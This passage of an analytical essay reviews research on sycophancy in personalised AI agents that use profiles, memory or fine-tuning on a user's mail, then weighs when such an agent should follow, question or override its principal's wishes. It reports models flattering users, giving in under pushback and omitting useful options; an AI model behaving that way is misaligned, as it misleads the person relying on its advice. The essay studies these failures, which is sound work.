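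An adapter trained on Mara's mail would learn her tone too. This may reduce the model's accuracy only slightly if she is blunt, and more if she is soothing. But her mail would also teach the model what she says about how long jobs take, whereas the warmth training did not change the content of the replies.

### Giving the model a profile or a memory

Most studies of profiles use invented people. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 38 students at American colleges, who sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages each over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had blamed the person asking in every case. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that this person had done anything wrong.

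The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile that summarised those conversations. Changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
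| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may be why it usually had more effect than the conversations it summarised. The result for Llama 4 Scout is less certain than the others, because the researchers left out the 38% of students' conversations with which the model produced gibberish. Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user. Unrelated conversations of the same length raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini.

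A model needs to know a person's views before it can reflect them, although it can flatter someone it knows little about. Students also rated how closely two models' explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving a model the student's conversations made no significant difference on its own. But when a model could accurately infer the student's politics, students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views on a four-point scale.

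Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether a profile has to fit the user. They wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to draw agreement from one invented person, and sent them to 14 models. They counted agreement as sycophancy only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification, since agreeing with a correct claim is accurate.

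Putting that person's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while using someone else's profile had little effect. All 14 models agreed more when given the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding came between the profile and the message, the average increase was only 2.4 points.

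The difference between matching and mismatched profiles helps explain why random descriptions hardly mattered in the law and philosophy questions. It also suggests that Mara's profile will matter most on subjects where she has a history, which are the ones she will ask about. The researchers designed every message to invite agreement, so the 7.0 points are not an estimate for ordinary use.

### Factual errors from personal history

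*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model with a memory system brings up personal details needlessly, gives repetitive answers, or defers to the user too much. Its 1,700 test items were built from the long-running conversations of 20 people. Adding memory lowered overall scores by between 26% and 61%.

One hundred of the items contain a false statement connected to the user's profile, and a higher score means the model resisted these statements better. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 without memory and 39 when it could retrieve the user's past conversations. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 92 to 60. These results are consistent with Kelley and Riedl's finding on factual questions once one considers what the profiles contained. Hu and colleagues wrote each false statement to fit the user's history, which gave the memory system something relevant to retrieve.

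They also looked at attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text when it computes the next one. Per token, the models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. The memory systems often retrieved something even when nothing was relevant. Asking the model to check its memories first, or condensing them, raised the benchmark score by up to 20%. However, the most effective fixes often made the model worse at recalling personal facts when it needed them.

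In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tried a more selective repair. Their benchmark, PFQABench, has 1,000 questions for 500 users. Half require the user's history, and half are factual questions chosen because they resemble the user's past conversations but can't be answered from them. With retrieved history in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B got only 8.8% of the factual questions right.

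The repair works on the model's internal state, the list of numbers that one of its layers produces while it processes a prompt. Let $h(x)$ be this state for question $x$ alone, and $h(x,u)$ the state when the prompt also contains the user's history $u$. The history has shifted the state by

$$v_u = h(x,u) - h(x)$$

A detector then estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the history is interfering with a factual answer. The system changes the state according to that estimate:

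$$\tilde h = \begin{cases} h(x,u) - v_u & \text{if } \hat p \ge \tau \\ h(x,u) + \gamma(\hat p - 0.5)\,s & \text{if } \hat p < \tau \end{cases}$$

At or above the threshold $\tau$, the system subtracts $v_u$, which removes the effect of the history at that layer. Below the threshold, it makes a smaller adjustment, with strength set by the constant $\gamma$, along $s$, the direction from the model's typical state on personal questions to its typical state on factual ones. With this repair, Llama's accuracy on factual questions rose from 8.8% to 80.4%, while its accuracy on personal questions fell only from 35.6% to 34.8%.

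The improvement is large, but the test exaggerates the original problem. The prompts told the model to answer from the chat history, even when the question was factual, and the main comparison doesn't include scores for the same models without the history. The detector may also have learned to tell the datasets apart, because the personal and factual questions came from different ones.

Sun and colleagues also had small models play students and learn facts from larger ones. Students with a personalised teacher were 10.5% less accurate than those with an ordinary one. However, the researchers told the ordinary teacher to give a detailed, step-by-step explanation and the personalised teacher to give a concise answer based on the chat history, which could account for much of the difference.

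### Skewed evaluations and missing options

A personalised answer can be accurate in every sentence and still favour the user's side. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with profiles that included the user's preferences. Its sycophancy score, where 100 means no sycophancy, combined cases where the user was at fault with questions that called for a neutral evaluation. Adding a profile lowered the score from 55.1 to 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 76.2 to 10.3 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell less, from 99.5 to 64.6.

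The researchers then reversed the preference in the profile, and 94.8% of the evaluations reversed with it. If Mara's profile said she liked fixed prices, a model that behaved this way would probably answer that fixed prices suited her business better than hourly rates, and it would probably give the opposite answer if the profile said she liked hourly rates. She could easily mistake either answer for independent support for her view.

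Personalised answers also left out useful options. Wang and colleagues paired 100 requests for advice with 50 invented people and, for each pair, listed the suggestions that would help that person. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful suggestions without the person's profile and 34% with it. The suggestions that it and the other models left out varied with attributes such as age and gender. Users are less likely to notice these omissions than flattery, because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

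Asking the model to first consider whether it needed the personal information stopped most of the irrelevant personal remarks but did less to reduce the skew. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had both a profile and retrieved memories, its sycophancy score improved only from 0.4 to 21.0.

The sycophancy score depends partly on how far an answer has shifted from a general one towards the user's preferences, but users sometimes want that shift. The answer should reflect Mara's preferences when she asks which accounting program would suit her, but not when she asks whether her prices are too low.

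### Tracing the agreement to its sources

A common explanation for sycophancy is that companies train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and that people choose the answer that agrees with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in three large datasets of such choices. The share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

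The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, so much of it was a preference for accurate answers. It also depended on who was choosing. When users made mistaken moral claims, people favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to an open website vote, but disagreement by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people from five countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these datasets, so their results weaken the usual explanation but don't rule it out.

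Another possible source of sycophancy is the AI judge that scores answers in some training. The researchers had a model write scoring rules from values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set of rules rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rules for 20 such values and, separately, on rules for their opposites. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time after training on the original values and 36.9% after training on the opposites. The researchers had picked these values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

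The matching profile had a larger effect than either set of scoring rules, though the experiments are too different for an exact comparison. This is fairly good news for Mara, because her developer can change a profile's contents much more easily than how a company trained the base model. But if the agent also learns from her approvals, it learns from her choices alone. If she likes answers that agree with her, no one else's choices will balance hers.

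### Advisers and peers

Kelley and Riedl argue that the effect of a user profile depends on the model's role. They wrote 500 short profiles of invented users and gave nine models one profile at a time, without saying how to use it. Another model then compared each personalised answer with one written without a profile and chose which showed more of a given quality. If it chose the personalised answer 50% of the time, the profile made no difference to that quality.

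| Quality | Personal advice | Moral judgment | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's emotions | 66% | 64% | Not measured |
| Suggests instead of directing | 70% | 68% | Not measured |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 27% | 51% | Not measured |
| Is more open and less confident | Not measured | Not measured | 70% |

On 250 personal advice questions, the personalised answers were gentler but challenged the user's framing more often. For example, if someone asked how to avoid regretting large purchases, a model that knew the person was anxious might suggest that the purchases were not the real problem. In 250 moral conflicts where the user was at fault, the user's profile didn't change how much the answers blamed the user. In 100 debates, the personalised models became less confident in their own positions. Kelley and Riedl conclude that profiles make models more independent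 as advisers but less independent as peers.

Their fifth dataset, GoalPref-Bench, is the closest to Mara's situation. It has 250 invented scenarios that set a long-term goal against an immediate preference, such as keeping to a budget while wanting reasons to buy something. Each also contains facts the person doesn't know, including what reaching the goal would take. The model's instructions give its purpose as helping the person reach the goal, but they also include reasons why giving in would please the person.

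One model, Qwen3 235B, played both the person and the assistant for ten rounds. The person kept objecting, asking for shortcuts and playing down the difficulties. With each round, the odds that the assistant would side with the person's immediate preference rose by a factor of about 1.4. Giving the assistant a profile of the person made no significant difference. When the person argued from personal experience, the odds of the assistant giving in were about 4.6 times as high as with ordinary objections. The same was true in debates, where the odds were about 2.4 times as high.

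These longer tests fit the explanation about roles less well than the single answers do. Kelley and Riedl count GoalPref-Bench as a peer setting, but an assistant instructed to help a client reach a goal is much more like an adviser. The assistant still gave in, because of how the person argued rather than what it knew about them, so the result is closer to the effect of a stated opinion than to that of a profile.

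The contrast between advice and debate also depends on how the researchers classified the answers. Hedging rose in both, but they treated it as a sign of lost independence in debates and as a matter of tone in advice. They never gave a model the same question in two roles, so the difference may come from the tasks. The strongest part of the argument is the finding that personalised advisers challenge the user's framing more, which held for eight of the nine models.

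### Casting the agent as Mara or as her adviser

Some of these experiments had a model play an invented user, but none tested a model as a copy of a real person. For a copy of Mara, "40 hours" is both the sycophantic answer and the faithful one, because she believes it.

An adviser can know as much about Mara as a copy does and use that knowledge differently. A copy would help her word the quote, while the advice results suggest that an adviser might ask why she never allows for revisions. It would probably ask gently, with reassurance and several uses of "perhaps". Kelley and Riedl warn that real users may read such an answer as agreement, even if it contains a challenge.

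A developer could therefore use a copy to write Mara's emails and a separate adviser, with its own instructions, to check the hours. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting the profile when a task requires correction. The adviser could see how long past jobs took without seeing what Mara thinks about them. It would still need the profile for other matters, such as knowing that she deliberately charges charities less.

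The adviser must also handle Mara's objections. If she replies that the client has already written all the text, that is a reason to lower the estimate. But the GoalPref-Bench results suggest that the adviser might also lower it without a reason, such as when she replies for the fourth time that she knows her own business. A developer could reduce this risk by having the adviser make a fresh estimate from the job records and any new facts, without the rest of the argument in its prompt.

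### From profiles to trained weights

None of these studies trained a model on one person's archive, so their results apply to a fine-tuned copy only by analogy. The nearest evidence comes from the warmth study, in which Ibrahim and colleagues also put their warmth instructions in the prompts of two models without training them. Prompting also raised errors, by up to 14 percentage points when users stated false beliefs, but the increases were smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. Prompt experiments may therefore show the direction of an effect but understate its size. However, this comparison covers only two models, and it tested a manner of speaking rather than a person's views.

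Fine-tuning on Mara's archive probably has a larger effect than giving the model her profile. The model can treat the beliefs in a profile as information about Mara, but fine-tuning on her mail makes "40 hours" a more likely answer even when nobody has stated an opinion. The effect of a profile also weakened when other text came between it and the question, whereas an adapter changes the computation for every token.

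The effect could also be smaller, because most of Mara's messages don't mention disputed facts and fine-tuning has generally been better at copying people's style than their opinions. The developer can also easily switch off the adapter, much as Sun and colleagues' repair removes the effect of the history, and compare the base model's answer to a factual question with the adapted model's.

The missing experiment would start with people who have large archives and find factual questions on which each person holds a mistaken view, along with questions on which they have expressed no view. From one base model, the researchers would build a version with a profile, a version with retrieval, a version fine-tuned on the person's own archive and a version fine-tuned on somebody else's. Each would answer once as the person and once as the person's adviser, with and without the person's opinion in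 the prompt. If $e$ is the error rate, the effect of learning the person's views is

$$\Delta = (e_{\text{own}} - e_{\text{other}})_{\text{mistaken view}} - (e_{\text{own}} - e_{\text{other}})_{\text{no view}}$$

Comparing the two archives controls for any general damage from fine-tuning on personal writing. Subtracting the difference on questions where the person has no view controls for the effect of their manner, such as unusual warmth. Suppose the error rates on mistaken views are 45% with the person's own archive and 30% with the other, and the rates where the person has no view are 22% and 20%. Then $\Delta$ is $(45 - 30) - (22 - 20) = 13$ percentage points. Those 13 points are successful imitation when the model answers as the person, but they are errors learned from the person when it answers as their adviser.

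## Who decides what the person's interests are?

The principal should usually decide what her interests are, because she lives with the results of the agent's work and knows things about her life that no record contains. But the agent still has to work out which of her judgments to follow. Mara wants different things when she is angry and when she is calm, and she might want something else if she knew more.

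Suppose a client who is late with a payment writes to a designer at eleven at night and calls her latest work amateurish. At midnight she writes a furious reply that ends the relationship, and tells her agent to send it. The agent could judge the reply by at least five standards.

| Standard | What it implies for the reply |
|---|---|
| What Mara wants now | Send it |
| What she says when she is calm | Hold it, if she has said that she regrets such replies |
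| What she would want if informed | Hold it if, for example, the client paid that evening and she hasn't noticed |
| Who she hopes to become | Hold it if she hopes to be more patient, send it if she hopes to stand up for herself |
| What is good for her, whatever she thinks | Depends on what makes a life go well, and on whether this client contributes to it |

### The case for and against each standard

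An agent that follows Mara's present wishes can't overrule her because it has misread her interests, and she stays responsible for her own mail. These are strong reasons to follow her present wishes when a mistake would do little harm or when only she can judge the matter. But if she asked the agent at noon to stop her from writing to clients at night, it would ignore that request at midnight. The standard also doesn't help when the agent answers mail while she sleeps, because she has no present wish then and the agent can only predict what she would want.

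The view she gives when calm is still her own, and the agent can ask for it in advance. If she also apologises the next morning for most of her angry replies, her behaviour matches what she says. But a calm judgment may not be a better one. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, whatever the time of delivery. The time of choosing is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so the choices look irrational, but that doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack was the right choice.

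Anger may affect Mara the way hunger affected the workers. At midnight she notices how the client treats her, but by morning she is thinking about what the client pays. If she has calmly forgiven the same client four times, her morning judgment may be the one that needs correcting.

The informed standard comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* recommends steering people towards choices that are better by their own judgment. By this they mean the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The standard works well when the person is missing a single fact. If the client paid at nine and Mara didn't see the notice, she would surely want to know before replying. The standard becomes harder to apply as the list of improvements grows. Nobody has observed Mara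 with unlimited cognitive abilities, so an agent would have to invent most of what she would want if she had them.

An agent trained only on Mara's past behaviour would work against her wish to change, while an agent that considers who she hopes to become can respect it. However, Lang (2025) points out in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that people's idea of who they want to be may be incomplete, unrealistic or contradictory, and that it changes over time. For example, Mara may want to be more patient and also to stop letting clients insult her.

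The last standard can help someone whose own judgments have all adapted to a bad situation. A freelancer who has put up with insults for years may no longer expect anything better, even on calm reflection. But someone else then has to decide what a good life is, and with a commercial agent that would probably be the developer. Infante and colleagues compare such paternalism to a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child really does want and enjoy the chocolate, so the parent is overruling the child, not correcting a mistake. Few adults would knowingly hire an agent to overrule them in this way.

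### Whether a true preference lies beneath the biased one

The calm and informed standards are attractive partly because they seem to reveal what Mara wanted all along. Economists have a method based on this idea that the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. When someone's choices are inconsistent for no apparent good reason, the economist treats some of them as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and uses that to measure the person's welfare.

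Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell. Under this assumption, a person has consistent underlying preferences but fails to act on them because of inattention, temptation and poor reasoning. Psychology explains these errors, but nobody explains how the inner agent forms its preferences.

In one experiment, students who had received a coffee mug and could sell it back put a median value of $7.12 on it. Students who chose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12, although both groups faced the same options. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly. But thinking about the inconsistency cannot show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

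The main argument Infante and colleagues make concerns Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If there were a rule for weighing health against pleasure, he could apply it, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a rule exists. His reasoning may therefore not settle the choice. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by taking it. So the choice can depend on the display even when the person choosing makes no errors.

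If a truly rational person must always have a settled preference, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and we would learn nothing from it about what Joe wanted.

Even a perfect reasoner with Mara's feelings might know everything about the client and still find that nothing settles how much income her dignity is worth. She would send the reply when angry and delete it when calm, without making a mistake either time, so an agent that claimed to have found her true preference would be choosing for her.

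The argument still allows for some mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that consumers go wrong when they pay more than they need to for identical electricity, because everyone can rank the tariffs by price. Mara's unused subscriptions are similar, and so are her low quotes, once she has said that she means to charge for all her hours. No comparable ranking exists for the angry reply. An agent can therefore be much more confident about correcting the subscriptions and quotes than about correcting the reply.

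Defenders of purification have tried to do without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. An agent following this approach wouldn't need to simulate an ideal Mara. It could point out that she wants both to keep the client and to send a message that would lose them. But she can resolve the conflict by giving up either wish, and consistency doesn't favour one over the other.

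*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies two principles that economists have to choose between when people's choices vary with context. Under normative context-independence, what is best for a person stays the same across contexts that shouldn't matter. Under consumer sovereignty, people's own choices determine what is best for them. If Mara chooses one thing at midnight and another at nine, her agent can't satisfy both principles. It has to either discount one of her choices on the grounds that the hour shouldn't matter, or respect both and accept that what is best for her changes overnight.

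### When the principal disowns her own aspirations

Lang, a philosopher at Oxford, asks how an adviser can serve the person its user hopes to become when that hope may change. He compares generic advisers, which apply a fixed creed such as utilitarianism or Calvinism, with personalised ones, which start from the user's own values. He prefers the personalised kind for three reasons. People have little reason to choose a generic adviser unless they already share its creed. Its advice on a matter such as a parent's end-of-life care doesn't take the particular family into account. And when the user's values change, it can only keep defending its creed.

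Lang's personalised adviser would learn from interviews, questionnaires and possibly the user's digital records. It would model both the user as they are now and their aspirational self, and give the advice most likely to narrow the gap. In his example, a host offers meat to the user, a lapsed vegetarian who had hoped to give it up again. The adviser appeals to that hope, and the user replies that this isn't who they want to be.

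Something similar could happen with Mara. Last spring she told her agent that she wanted to answer rude clients politely. When it reminds her of this at midnight, she says that she is finished with being polite. Lang gives three possible explanations for such a reply:

- The model is wrong. Mara never much wanted to be polite, and the agent mistook a passing remark for an ambition.
- Her values have changed. She did want it, but years of late payments have convinced her that politeness doesn't work.
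- She is excusing a lapse. She still wants to be polite, and denying it makes the reply easier to send.

Lang uses the term "Anchoring Problem" for the problem of choosing between these explanations and deciding how to respond. An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps to the values the user started with, and may hold Mara to an ambition she has outgrown. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she says now, and may help her explain away every lapse.

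Her wording can help the adviser tell the two cases apart, since "I never wanted that" suggests that its model of her was wrong, while "I no longer want that" suggests that her values have changed. But this is reliable only if she is truthful and knows her own mind, and someone excusing a lapse could say either.

Lang takes a further test from the philosopher Agnes Callard, who distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In an extrinsic conflict, a person wants two things that compete only because of circumstances. For example, a visitor with one day in a town may want both to hike and to hear its orchestra. In an intrinsic conflict, the desires oppose each other directly, so the person can't see the matter from both points of view at once. Lang agrees with Callard that weakness of will occurs only in intrinsic conflicts. If Mara just has to choose between answering the client and going to bed,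 the adviser can treat the choice as a question of priorities. If she wants to hurt the client and also wants to be someone who has no such wish, she may be giving in to a weakness.

By default, Lang's adviser would support the view the user has endorsed after deliberation. Lang doesn't make this an absolute rule, because people sometimes act better than their considered judgment. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn lies to slave hunters to protect Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and feels guilty because he believes he is doing wrong. An adviser that defended Huck's considered values would have told him to hand Jim over. Mara's anger could likewise be the first sign that she should drop the client.

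### Reasoning it through together

Lang proposes that the adviser and the user work out the explanation together, which he calls co-reasoning. The adviser contributes what it sees across the record, perhaps that Mara has sent nine such replies in two years and apologised for seven. Mara adds what the record leaves out, such as what the client said on the phone and how she felt after her last apology. Each has to give reasons for doubting the other.

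The adviser can ask Mara for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated than when it is small and has an obvious cause. She has to prove only that her values have really changed, not that the new ones are good. Feeling that she has betrayed herself would suggest a lapse, whereas feeling detached from her old ambition would suggest a real change. If the evidence remains unclear, the adviser leaves its models unchanged and waits.

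A calculation shows why waiting can help. Suppose that the agent gives a 10% chance to a real change in Mara's values and a 90% chance to a lapse, having ruled out a wrong model. If her values had changed, she would disown the old ambition at midnight 90% of the time. If she were having a lapse, she would do so 50% of the time. Once she has disowned it, the probability of a real change is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 0.17$$

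The next morning she says the same thing. Suppose that she would do this 90% of the time after a real change but only 10% of the time after a lapse. The probability then rises to

$$\frac{0.17 \times 0.9}{0.17 \times 0.9 + 0.83 \times 0.1} \approx 0.65$$

The morning statement is much stronger evidence, because someone excusing a lapse would seldom say the same thing after a night's sleep. The second figure is probably too high, since people like to stay consistent with what they have already said. All the percentages depend on a theory of how people change their minds.

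Lang accepts that the adviser needs such a theory and can't be neutral about it. He considers letting each user choose the theory but finds this self-defeating, because an adviser that used its theory to approve a change to that theory would undermine the authority by which it approved the change. So the developer decides what counts as a lapse, even in a system that otherwise takes its values from Mara.

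The agent could also change Mara's values while talking with her to discover them. Lang calls this the interference problem. People tend to give machines more authority than they deserve, so if the agent tells Mara that deep down she is a peacemaker, she may believe it and start to behave like one. He suggests that the adviser should keep to text and plainly stated facts by default, and let users choose a more forceful style. He also points out that friends and advertisers already influence what people value, though they don't usually have access to eight years of a person's mail.

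The agent may also give way too easily. In Kelley and Riedl's experiments, models gave in more when people argued from personal experience, and Mara would argue from her experience with clients. Co-reasoning could therefore favour people who argue well over people who have really changed. It could also be hard on anyone who can't explain a change they are sure of. Lang leaves to future work the question of how to treat users who have little self-insight or little capacity for long discussion.

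Lang's proposal also concerns an adviser, which doesn't send mail for the user. Its only sanction is to refuse to revise its models, and it may not veto what the user does. Mara's agent has to either send the reply or hold it while the discussion goes on, and at midnight she may not want a discussion. Lang's account helps the agent interpret what she says, but the agent needs another rule for what to do before the interpretation is settled.

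### Steering that comes only from the principal

*Guardian Angels* demands that nothing steer the principal except the principal. This protects Mara from a developer's idea of the good life, and from an agent that reshapes her into someone easier to serve. But the demand doesn't settle which of her own instructions should win when they conflict. If she asks the agent in the morning to hold her late-night replies, and at midnight tells it to send one at once, both instructions come from her.

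It also needs an account of steering. Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch, whom Infante and colleagues discuss, distinguish rational persuasion from what they call shaping, which uses flaws in people's decision-making to get them to choose one option. Telling Mara that this client provides a fifth of her income would be persuasion, while hiding the "send" button under three menus would be shaping, even if she later approved of the result. On this view, persuasion leaves her in control, so the agent can offer facts she hadn't asked for without breaking the rule.

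Hausman and Welch want to protect the person's control, but Infante and colleagues object that the person they have in mind is again the inner rational agent, who responds only to reasons. The real Mara also responds to the order in which facts are presented, the tone and the time of day. Even a neutral reminder about her income draws her attention to money, just as late afternoon drew the workers' attention to chocolate. Her agent can't avoid influencing her, but it can be open about the influence and let her decide in advance what kinds she will accept.

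Lang sets one limit on that choice. He thinks nobody can coherently use personalisation to submit to an adviser that then disregards their identity and point of view, much as John Stuart Mill argued that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery. Mara can ask her agent to hold her replies for a night, but an agent that permanently held everything she wrote because of one request years earlier would no longer be serving her.

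### Deciding for patients who cannot decide

Medicine has long experience of making decisions for people by predicting what they would want. When a patient is unconscious or too confused to choose, someone else, often a relative, has to decide. If the patient left instructions that cover the case, doctors usually follow them. Otherwise, the person deciding chooses either what the patient would have chosen, which is called substituted judgement, or what would be best for the patient, which is called the best-interests standard. Many American states put substituted judgement first and turn to best interests when nobody knows what the patient would have wanted. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 uses best interests but requires the person deciding to consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, so the two standards often lead to the same decision.

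A copy of Mara applies substituted judgement all day, and the medical evidence on how well people do this is discouraging. In a 2006 review, *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, most of them relatives. The surrogates had to predict which treatment choices the patients would make in hypothetical medical situations. They were right 68% of the time; random guessing on a question with two answers would be right 50% of the time. Surrogates did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. Other research suggests that relatives often predict what they would want for themselves, much as a copy falls back on its base model.

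These results led Wendler and Annette Rid to propose a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in various situations, then use characteristics such as age and sex to predict what an unconscious patient would choose. The predictor might be at least as accurate as a relative, and it would spare families some of the burden of deciding.

Critics reply that accuracy isn't enough. If 80% of people in Mara's demographic group would refuse a treatment, a prediction based on that figure could match her choice without drawing on anything she cares about. The critics conclude that using it fails to respect her as someone who makes her own decisions. Others, including Wendler, answer that patients who can't choose lose more when they receive treatment they would have refused than when such a prediction is used.

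In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version to meet this objection. They would fine-tune a language model on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, and possibly on records of past medical decisions. The model would fully imitate the patient, answering a doctor's question about dialysis or a ventilator as the patient would. Because it draws on the person's own words, there is more reason to think its answer reflects their values than a statistic about people of the same age does.

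That claim depends on the writing containing the answer. Few people discuss ventilators in their email, and the survey twins did badly on questions their records didn't cover. A model could still produce a moving refusal of treatment in the patient's voice, and the family would find that harder to doubt than a percentage. People's views change with illness, and some accept treatment that they were sure, when healthy, they would refuse. A predictor trained on the healthy person's writing would miss this. Privacy is another objection, since someone who wrote to a friend never agreed to let that letter decide their treatment.

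In a 1992 study, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how much freedom a surrogate should have to override their written instructions if that seemed best. Thirty-nine percent wanted to give no leeway, 31% wanted to give complete leeway, and the rest fell in between. No single rule would have suited them all, even though their medical situations were much the same, but each patient could say how much leeway to give. Mara's agent can likewise ask her, on an ordinary morning, how strictly it should hold her to what she says when calm.

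Surrogates also decide only when the patient can't, and this limit on the precedent matters more for Mara than the accuracy figures. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an unwise decision alone doesn't make someone unable to decide, and a person who is angry at midnight is far more able to decide than one who is unconscious. Mara can answer a question now and another in the morning, so her agent seldom needs to substitute a prediction for her decision. When she is asleep and a client is waiting, the agent is closer to a surrogate's position, though usually only for a few hours.

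### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

A developer who builds Mara's agent on a company's commercial model also takes on that company's rules. OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the Model Spec's five core values is human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new part of the Model Spec explains how a model should use conversations and memories to work out what someone wants.

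The Spec gives an example similar to Mara's emails. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a writer on AI, quotes the passage at length. The passage warns against following instructions only literally, and also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant facts, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. "On reflection a user might regret sending an angry email", and the model can raise this when appropriate. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as "a decision the ...".

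Of the five standards, OpenAI uses informed and calm preferences to decide what the model should mention, but leaves the decision to the user's present choice. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the AI should warn people that they are being idiots and then let them be idiots. Because the rule doesn't require finding Mara's true preference, it mostly avoids the objection of Infante and colleagues. But if she reads the warning at midnight and tells the model to go ahead, the model follows that instruction over her calmer judgment.

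Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks its Claude models to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and to care about their long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes. It accepts people's reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. When a legal activity endangers only the person asking for help, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. The legal publication Lawfare counts at least fourteen values that the document lists "in no particular order", including "people's autonomy and right to self-determination" and "individual wellbeing". It complains that the document leaves Claude to weigh them.

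Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas the constitution emphasises character and virtue. Under either document, the model would probably respond to Mara's reply by mentioning the likely regret and then doing as she asked. Anthropic's constitution gives separate weight to her long-term wellbeing, so a model following it might press the point harder, but it would be harder to predict when. The Spec is clearer about who decides, though Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

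A copy is one of the difficult cases. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its mainline, general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The user in OpenAI's example is present and wants to send an email. Mara hasn't decided anything if the client's insult arrives while she is asleep and her copy predicts that she would send a furious reply. The Spec's warning about predictions concerns what she might choose on reflection, but its reasoning also applies to what she might choose in anger, since a copy that sends the reply because she probably would have is treating a prediction as her decision.

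## When should the agent copy, ask or depart?

An agent should depart from its principal's behavior without asking when the principal would probably endorse the change and a mistake would do little harm. It should ask when a mistake would do much more harm than a question would, and copy the principal when a departure is unlikely to help. A short calculation makes these conditions exact.

### The value of each option

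Suppose Mara's agent predicts that she would do one thing but thinks another would serve her better. Let $p$ be the probability that she would endorse the departure on reflection. If she would, departing gains her $G$ compared with copying. If she wouldn't, it costs her $L$. A question costs $c$, which covers her time and the interruption. If copying counts as zero, the three options are worth

$$V_{\text{copy}} = 0 \qquad V_{\text{depart}} = pG - (1-p)L \qquad V_{\text{ask}} = pG - c$$

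The value of asking assumes, for now, that her answer is always right. The agent then departs only when she would endorse it, so it never causes the loss. Comparing the options in pairs gives three conditions:

- Departing beats copying when $p > L/(G+L)$.
- Asking beats copying when $pG > c$.
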